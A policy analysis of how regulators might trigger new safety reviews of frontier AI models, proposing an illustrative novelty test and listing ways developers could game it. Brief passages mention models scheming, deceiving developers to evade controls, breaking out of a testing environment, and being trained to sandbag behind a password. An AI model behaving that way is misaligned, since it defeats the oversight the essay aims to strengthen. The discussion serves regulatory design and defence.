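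### Fixed capability thresholds

Thresholds have the most support among AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds them in nine of twelve company policies. They are based on danger itself, and a long series of small updates cannot change them. Many critics of the present thresholds object mainly to who sets them. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations.

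Vague wording is another common complaint. OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and observers could reasonably disagree about what that meant. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Finding a flaw in unfamiliar code might be one such skill for hacking. Companies could then test for the same skills and notice a danger earlier.

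However, a threshold only covers dangers that somebody has listed. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, although tests of the company's later o1 model raised that concern. A trigger based on new behaviour could have prompted a closer look before anyone had written a threshold for scheming.

### Calendars and licences

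When reviews follow a fixed calendar, nobody has to decide whether a model is new, and a company cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Unchanged models also get reviewed again. But if reviews are six months apart, a dangerous model released at a random time will wait three months for review on average. Both Anthropic's reporting calendar and the EU code therefore require extra work after large changes, which in effect adds a novelty trigger.

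Licensing, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce, avoids the wait. A similar 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit systems above a compute threshold for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The best argument for a licence is that some releases are irreversible, because no regulator can get a model's weights back once people have downloaded them.

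The American government has already tried an informal version. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched it broadly only after the Trump administration approved the launch.

Licensing would also delay improvements. If the rule covered every release, OpenAI would have needed approval for its October 2025 update, which made ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would ease the shortage of government testers by relying on independent verification organisations. Even so, a licensing office would probably want a shorter procedure for minor updates, and it would need a novelty test to decide which updates qualify.

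### Overseeing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize novelty triggers more directly. They argue that a definition of "new model" broad enough to include every tweak would be unworkable, and that a narrower one could easily miss the changes that matter, because nobody is sure which technical features cause the risks. They propose regulating companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

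They compare AI companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Similarly, poor security at an AI company could let a rival country steal a secret algorithm, and no test of the company's models would reveal that weakness. A company might also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own review, even though the two would be dangerous together.

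Covering companies also keeps the number of regulated parties small. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that its strictest duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to address outdated thresholds by having the Commerce Department's AI centre develop a definition of frontier models that changes as capabilities do.

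Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a "substantial capability gain" or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new training method.

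Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme still contains a novelty trigger, though with a better unit of comparison, the company's whole collection of models and systems. A "substantial capability gain" is measured against what the company had before, so somebody has to choose a baseline and decide how large a gain is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that nothing of legal significance would depend on telling old models from new under their scheme, but this is true only of the labels "old" and "new". Ending arguments about those labels would still be a real improvement.

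It would not cover a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

Others would change who oversees developers. Lawfare describes a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government supervisor and the courts would hear appeals. Critics fear that such a body would stifle the industry or be captured by it. Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He later introduced the licensing bill, so he evidently considers the two approaches compatible.

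### Uses and incidents

A trigger based on use focuses review on uses that could hurt people. The same model may need little scrutiny when it writes birthday poems and a great deal when it assesses loan applications. American chemical law has a similar rule for significant new uses, and a Texas bill considered in early 2025, HB 1709, applied the idea to AI in employment, banking and other services.

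Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the Texas bill would have covered far too much. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that users could detect a tendency to deceive that a model had learned in training. This is a strong objection to relying on use alone, but a weaker one to requiring the developer to review a model again when customers start using it in a new way.

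Incidents provide real-world evidence that no test can fully replace. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down dangerous models. OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident days earlier, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The same month, Representative Erin Houchin spoke of an advanced system breaking out of its developer's testing environment, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Representative Obernolte's office. A novelty trigger tied to public release would not cover a system still in testing.

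The drawback is that something must go wrong first, though it need not be a disaster. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of critical incident in the FRONTIER Act, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model.

### An unchanged model can become more dangerous

A model's weights may stay the same while people learn to do more with them. Suppose reviewers give a model ten minutes for each hacking task and it scores 40. A year later, users run it for ten hours with better tools and it scores 65. Nobody has released a new model, so a rule that requires review only at release would not trigger a new one.

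If the developer added the tools or the running time, reviewers should compare whole systems, including their tools and computing power. If outsiders added them, a novelty trigger helps little, however newness is defined, because the developer has made no change that could set it off. Somebody has to retest old models with current methods, on a schedule or after an incident.

### When a similar model is already available

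According to the marginal-risk argument, a regulator should judge a model by how much it adds to the harm people can already do. If attackers can download an equally capable model, delaying a new one inconveniences honest users without stopping attackers. This is a sensible way to decide where safeguards will do the most good.

The result depends on the baseline, and companies use different ones. METR quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could pass if another one already offers the same help.

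Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best existing model and 6% with a new one. The new model raises the chance by five percentage points over the 2021 baseline but by only one over the latest. If regulators ignored any increase below two points and always used the latest baseline, companies could take turns adding one point each. Every release would pass, and after ten of them the novice's chance would have risen from 5% to 15%.

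The existing model may also be a poor standard of safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court recognised that clearing a medical device as equivalent to an earlier, unreviewed device did not show that it was safe. Availability is also a matter of degree, since a free chatbot can give an ability to millions of people who could not have run a downloadable model with the same ability.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test involves no comparison with other models.

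The EU code applies the marginal-risk argument in one narrow case. A company need not follow the code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. That commitment is meant to prevent theft, including by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The company must still evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report on it.

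This is probably the best place to use the argument, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. But the waiver does not specify which capabilities have to be inferior. An open model might be better at mathematics and coding while the protected one is better at virology. A company that compared only overall ability might then stop guarding the virology skill a thief wanted. Comparing the models separately for each risk, as the code does for "similarly safe" models, would be safer.

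A novelty trigger can avoid most of these problems if a model is exempt from review only when it is similar to an earlier model that somebody has reviewed and whose risks they found acceptable. Similarity to a model already on the market would not be enough.

### Small changes near a danger level

As in the earlier hacking example, a small gain can cross a threshold while a large one falls well short of it. But the small gain may go undetected, because tests can miss an ability that a model has.

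Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this mathematically. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−r × d). Here d is how far the model's true ability exceeds the threshold, r is the sensitivity of the tests, and e is about 2.718. With an invented sensitivity of 0.1 per point, the results are:

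| Points above the threshold | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 86% |

The tests would usually miss a model that had just crossed the danger threshold. One remedy is to set an alarm below that threshold. If the danger begins at 60 and the alarm is set at 50, there is a 63% chance that the tests will have triggered it by the time a model reaches 60. The EU code similarly requires a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities that testers failed to draw out.

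A regulator could combine this with a novelty trigger by reviewing only large changes when a model is well below the alarm, and almost any change once it is above. Large changes below the alarm would still deserve some attention, because a model that has jumped from 20 to 45 has lost most of the margin that made the earlier finding reassuring. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that a sudden advance doesn't outpace both kinds of test.

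### Which triggers can be combined

Suppose a regulator requires a review when a hacking score has risen by ten points since the last review, when it reaches 60, every six months, and after a serious incident. The triggers would respond to four events as follows:

| Event | Ten-point rise | Score of 60 | Six months | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update raises the score from 20 to 45 | Review | No | Later | No |
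| An update raises it from 58 to 61 | No | Review, if tests show it | Later | No |
| An update leaves the score at 45, but the model starts deceiving its developer | No | No | Later | Review, if somebody notices |
| Users' new tools raise an unchanged model from 45 to 65 | Only after a retest | Only after a retest | Later | Only if something goes wrong |

These four can work together, and the law could still use company size to decide who must follow them. Scheduled reviews are particularly useful because they do not depend on anyone noticing a change. Licensing fits only if minor updates get a shorter procedure, since a novelty trigger would serve no purpose if every release got full tests. Regulators should consider the marginal-risk argument after the review, when they choose safeguards. If the argument could cancel the review, one company's careless release would let other companies skip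 theirs.

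## How would a novelty test for AI be written, and how would it be gamed?

A regulator who wanted a novelty trigger alongside a capability threshold, a review schedule and an incident rule would have to write out all six parts of the trigger. The test below is an illustration with invented numbers. Nobody has proposed it as a law, but most of its clauses are based on existing rules or proposals.

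### An illustrative test

1. The baseline is the "reference", meaning the last version of the system to go through a full review. A version that skipped any part of the review cannot become the reference.
2. The unit is the whole system as users receive it: weights, standing instructions, tools, memory, filters and the computing power spent on each answer.
3. There are two measures of difference, both using scores out of 100. One adds up the changes in four broad domains of ability. The other looks separately at each dangerous ability, such as hacking, and each safeguard or tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests.
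4. A broad total above 10 calls for a full review. A change above 5 in any specific score calls for a review of whatever that score affects. If the reference is within 10 points of a danger threshold, any rise beyond testing error is enough.
5. An outside evaluator decides. The developer has to show that the change is within the limits, and if the results are unclear, the system gets the review.
6. The review comes before release. Changes that the developer and the evaluator agreed in advance are exempt if they pass the agreed tests. The developer sends a short notice of every exempt change, and every system gets a full review at least every six months.

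The fixed baseline resembles the reference design that an FAA advisory committee has described for aircraft. Anthropic has tried something similar for AI. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Because the baseline was a particular model, it did not move with each release.

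Small changes could also be tracked with a running total of the differences between successive versions, but testing errors would then add up too. If two tests of an identical model differ by 6 points in total, five updates that change nothing could produce a running total of 30. Comparing the fifth update directly with the reference includes that error only once, but the developer has to keep the reference in working order.

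The choice of unit follows aviation. A company that wants to add winglets to an airliner needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues explain that this certificate covers both the new part and its effect on the original aircraft. Rules on changes to AI are often vaguer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that they do not always specify how to treat an updated prompt or document index.

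The test uses two measures because a broad score can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. The idea of naming the specific scores in advance comes from India's patent law, but the test restores safety as a relevant property. Even closely related models need testing on these scores. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by 44 model versions, found that versions of the same family resembled each other only moderately. An earlier version's good record is therefore fairly weak evidence about the next one.

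### Who has to prove what

An outside evaluator can catch honest mistakes like the one at San Onofre and has less reason to want a particular answer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, reports that one justification for the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy was that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. Reaching one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer that decides whether its own model is new has the same incentive.

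Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on continued business from Anthropic and similar companies. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic selects the reviewers itself, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under the illustrative test, it would be safer for the regulator to assign the reviewers.

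The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a precedent for placing the burden of proof on the provider. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and cannot win the exemption by pointing to its safeguards. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. An exemption under the illustrative test should lapse in the same way.

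Williams and colleagues describe how European and British drug regulators let manufacturers make minor changes with a notification but require approval for major ones. Agreeing on changes in advance goes further, but it works only if the agreement covers test results. A promise to limit the amount of fine-tuning, which a developer might prefer, would not be enough, because Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

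The six-month deadline for a review comes from Anthropic's policy and the EU code. A shorter interval might do harm, since Anthropic once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline and reported that the extra days had improved the tests.

### Six cases

Suppose the reference scores 40 for hacking, the danger threshold is 60, and the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. The table compares three rules on six kinds of release. The developer makes the changes in every case except the fifth.

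| Release | Change from the reference (invented) | Illustrative test | EU one-third rule | Anthropic's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much abler successor, trained further with a tenth of the original compute | Broad total 30, hacking +18 | Full review | Same model | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Broad total 4, refusals −2 | Notice only | Same model | No |
| Old model with new tools | Broad total 6, hacking +15 | Hacking review | Same model | Unclear |
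| Five small updates | Broad total 5, hacking +10 by the end | Hacking review from the third update | Same model | Probably not |
| Outsider's fine-tune that removes refusals | Broad total 1, refusals −90 | Safeguards review | Too little compute | Does not apply |
| Small model trained to imitate the large one | Broad total 14, refusals −8 | Full review | Probably the same model | No |

The EU column makes European law look weaker than it is. The one-third rule only determines whether someone has become the provider of a new model. Under the EU code of practice, a developer would still have to update its safety report for the successor, and probably for the new tools.

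The one-third rule is of little use as a novelty test here, though, because it never applies to the original provider. The successor would count as new only if the developer started again with another large training run. The guidelines also mention distillation and compression among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

An earlier draft might have caught the successor, but accounts of the draft's compute limit differ. If the limit was a third of the original model's compute, the successor's tenth would have been too little. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives a much lower limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of its compute is a thousand times that limit. By that account, the draft would have caught this successor and probably almost every other substantial update to a large model.

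Anthropic's trigger works correctly for the successor, provided that Anthropic itself judges the successor "significantly more capable". The trigger is harder to apply to the old model with new tools, because it refers to releasing a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard tools as external to the model and able to improve its performance without modifying it. If Anthropic took the same view, an unchanged model could gain 15 points for hacking without setting off the trigger.

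In the illustrative test, each of the five small updates adds two points for hacking, so the third passes the limit of five. A review of hacking alone does not create a new reference, so the fourth and fifth updates each need another hacking review. The developer could avoid these repeat reviews by asking for a full review early. Letting a partial review reset the baseline for hacking would also avoid them, but the developer could then assemble a baseline from several versions without anyone having tested the combination as a whole.

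### The outsider and the imitator

Removing refusals takes far too little compute to set off the one-third rule. Williams and colleagues suggest a more direct trigger, under which anyone who intentionally or knowingly altered a covered model's safeguards would have to register with the authorities. That person would then have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

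This should work for companies, but an anonymous person who uploads a modified model is unlikely to register. The better protection is probably to test a downloadable model before release with its refusals removed. If the model is safe in that form, the review still holds when an outsider later removes the refusals. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could exempt modifications of models that pass this test.

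The illustrative test's least convincing result is for the small imitation model. The model's broad total is 14 because it is weaker than the large model in every domain and the sum counts losses the same as gains. The resulting full review is probably unnecessary. The drop in refusals is worth checking, since a model that copies another's skills may not copy its refusals equally well, but a review of the safeguards would be enough. The regulator could count only gains in the broad total, but it might then miss a model that has become worse at something people rely on, such as medical advice.

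The EU rules are weaker when a different company makes the imitation. Its model counts as new, but the company can leave out the compute used to train the large model. It must count the compute used to generate any training answers that are not publicly accessible, including those it discarded. Suppose it uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers and 2 × 10²⁴ for training. The total of 3 × 10²⁴ is well below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, even if the small model keeps most of the ability of a model that took ten times as much compute. Under the illustrative test, a company's first model gets a full review because the company has no reviewed version to use as a reference.

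The illustrative test requires some kind of review in five of the six cases, which is not necessarily a good result. If a full review takes 20 working days and a partial one takes five, the two full and five partial reviews in the table would take 65 working days. Companies would have a strong reason to look for ways around the test.

### Obeying the letter of the law

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies how companies might game the EU AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It lists only strategies that comply with the Act's wording, defeat its purpose, and are worth the money.

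The incentives they describe are plausible. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Outright violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company therefore gains most by obeying the wording while keeping its product out of the expensive categories.

Most of the strategies are predictions. The Act was too new for much evidence of actual avoidance, so Yew and colleagues rely heavily on parallels from other industries. They acknowledge that courts may reject some of the strategies, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions. For example, a company might develop a small, efficient model to stay below a compute limit.

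### Splitting a change

A developer could try to avoid a review by dividing one large change into several small ones. The study does not discuss this tactic, but the history of regulation has clear examples, such as the piecemeal rebuilding of power plants that the EPA's 20% rule would have allowed. The illustrative test removes most of the benefit of splitting a change because it compares every update with the same fixed reference, so the fifth update faces the same limit as the first.

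A developer could still stop just short of the limit. Williams and colleagues warn that a company can avoid a compute limit by ending its fine-tuning slightly early. Stopping short matters less here, since a hacking score 4.9 points above that of a fully reviewed version is a small change however the developer got there.

A bigger problem is that a developer could pass by luck. Suppose an update has really added six points, but testing error gives each version of it a 30% chance of scoring below the limit. A developer who trains three almost identical versions has a 66% chance that at least one will pass, and can submit that one. The evaluator should therefore see every test run, including the failures. FDA guidance on AI devices already recommends something close to this. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a manufacturer should keep a record of any planned change that fails its pass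 mark. The drawback is that developers would have to disclose much more of their internal testing.

### Choosing a flattering comparison

Novartis compared its cancer drug with a version two steps earlier to make the improvement look larger. An AI developer trying to avoid a new review would want the improvement to look smaller, so it would usually compare its new system with the most capable model it has already had reviewed.

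Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and its cheap, fast model scores 35. The next fast model scores 58, which is 23 points above its predecessor but two points below the best model. OpenAI relied on a comparison with its best models when it explained why it had not published a system card for GPT-4.1. Clause 1 of the illustrative test would therefore need to specify that a new model is compared with the last reviewed version of the same product. This will cause some false alarms, because the review of the best model may already have covered the new abilities. But a short review is still justified, because a cheap model can give many more people access to those abilities.

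The developer can also choose tests that favor it. Yew and colleagues call this "benchmark shopping" and describe a more deceptive version, in which a developer trains a model to do badly on purpose. In experiments they cite, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password determined how well they performed on a test. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that reduced their emissions during tests.

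*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* recommends running the same fixed tests on every new version. This makes results comparable across versions, but a developer who knows the tests can train for them. The evaluator could instead write new questions each time and give them to both the reference version and the new one. Neither the developer nor the model would have seen the questions before, and the scores would still be comparable. The evaluator would have to run every test twice and keep writing questions. They would probably also need access to the weights to look for hidden abilities.

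### Moving ability outside the model

When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues expect the same kind of substitution in AI. A company that uses someone else's high-risk system might change its behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

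Making the whole system the unit of comparison closes this gap but causes many more false alarms. If a company edits its standing instructions about 50 times a year, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a significant change, the company should expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 92% chance of at least one. Repeating the test after each alarm would reduce the number. If the errors are independent, a harmless edit has a 0.25% chance of failing twice, which means one false alarm every eight years on average. But repeating the test would also clear some real changes that are only slightly above the limit.

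Routine updates are good candidates for agreement in advance. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* gives the example of a medical system whose library of clinical guidelines changes every quarter, and recommends documenting such updates even if nobody treats them as changes to the model. The developer and evaluator could agree that after each update the system only needs to pass the same set of medical questions.

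Agents are harder to check because their behaviour varies from one run to the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider must be able to replay an agent's choice of tools and updates to its memory. Without records of these, the provider cannot tell ordinary variation from a real shift in behaviour. Keeping the records takes storage and may expose users' private information.

Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might also place a person between the AI and the outcome, then argue that the system only gives advice. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so adding a person may not reduce the risk. An evaluator could therefore test an agent with an operator who approves every action. This would overstate the risk where people really do check the AI's proposals, so the company should be able to submit evidence of how often its staff reject them.

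### Changing the name

In 2001 Chrysler sold a small car designed to count as a "light truck", a category with easier environmental rules. An AI company can do something similar by keeping the name of an old model, calling a release a preview, or describing a product by its least regulated use. For example, Yew and colleagues think a company might sell schools a model that is good at teaching but call it "general-purpose", because a system designed for education could face stricter rules for high-risk systems.

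Names have no effect under the illustrative test, so the evaluator needs another way to identify each version. One possibility is a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. The developer would send the fingerprint with its notice and list the instructions, tools and intended uses. Saving the same weights in a different file format would change the fingerprint, though it cannot affect how the model behaves. The developer would have to explain such changes in the notice, and the evaluator would have to check a sample of the explanations.

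A different problem arises when one company puts its own label on another's model. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it next. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, requiring developers to record which model they started from and how they changed it. If someone found a dangerous fault in the original model, regulators could then trace the models derived from it. The rule would mean more paperwork for small developers, and people deliberately hiding a model's origin would probably not comply.

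Evaluators also cannot tell from the fingerprint alone what a product is for. They would have to look at how customers use it, and developers may not want to monitor their customers that closely. Yew and colleagues add that providers have a reason to describe the intended use as narrowly as possible, because a customer who goes beyond it can become legally responsible instead of the provider.

### Keeping a model inside the company

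The international rules on whaling exempted scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 whales a year under that exemption. The AI Act similarly exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues warn that companies could label commercial work as research, or let results from an exempt project end up in a product and deliberately overlook it.

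The Commission's guidelines partly limit this. They treat a general-purpose model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps only with the company's own research might still be outside the rules.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering that gap. At a minimum, the company counts any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risks. But Anthropic could still take about seven months to publicly cover a model that entered use just after the cutoff for a regular risk report, unless the model triggered the separate 30-day rule. The cutoff can fall up to 30 days before the report is published, and the next report may come six months later.

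Clause 6 of the illustrative test refers to release, so it would miss internal models. The regulator could make the duty start when a developer first uses a model for real work rather than only for testing. But developers produce many internal versions, and reviewing each one before use would slow ordinary research, including safety research. A narrower rule would cover only models that exceed the limits in clause 4 and can act for long periods without supervision. Evaluators could begin reviewing those models while the developer ran them under tight restrictions.

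The imitation case gives developers another reason to keep models internal. A company might never release its largest model but use it to train a small one for customers. If the rules covered only the small model, nobody outside the company would examine the large one, even though employees or thieves could misuse it. The notice for the small model should therefore name the large model used to train it.

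### Safety fixes that arrive late

All these countermeasures slow the release of updates, including those that make the system safer. OpenAI's October 2025 change to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress would almost certainly have exceeded the five-point limit for a tendency. Suppose a model has a million conversations a week with people in distress, and a fix would reduce the share of harmful replies from 2% to 0.5%. Waiting four weeks for a review would mean 60,000 extra harmful replies.

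The test therefore needs an exception for fixes. A developer could release a fix immediately if it passed a short set of tests, but would have to keep the previous version ready in case something went wrong and complete the review within 30 days.

But the exception for safety fixes creates a new loophole. Owners of coal plants described large rebuilding projects as routine maintenance, and AI developers would have as much reason to describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes. The developer should have to identify the fault before releasing the fix, and show that no dangerous ability has risen by more than the tests' margin of error. Some real fixes would fail the second condition, because training that makes a model better at recognising an attack may also make it better at carrying one out. Those fixes would have to wait for the evaluator's review, unless the regulator allowed an emergency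 release to a limited group of users.
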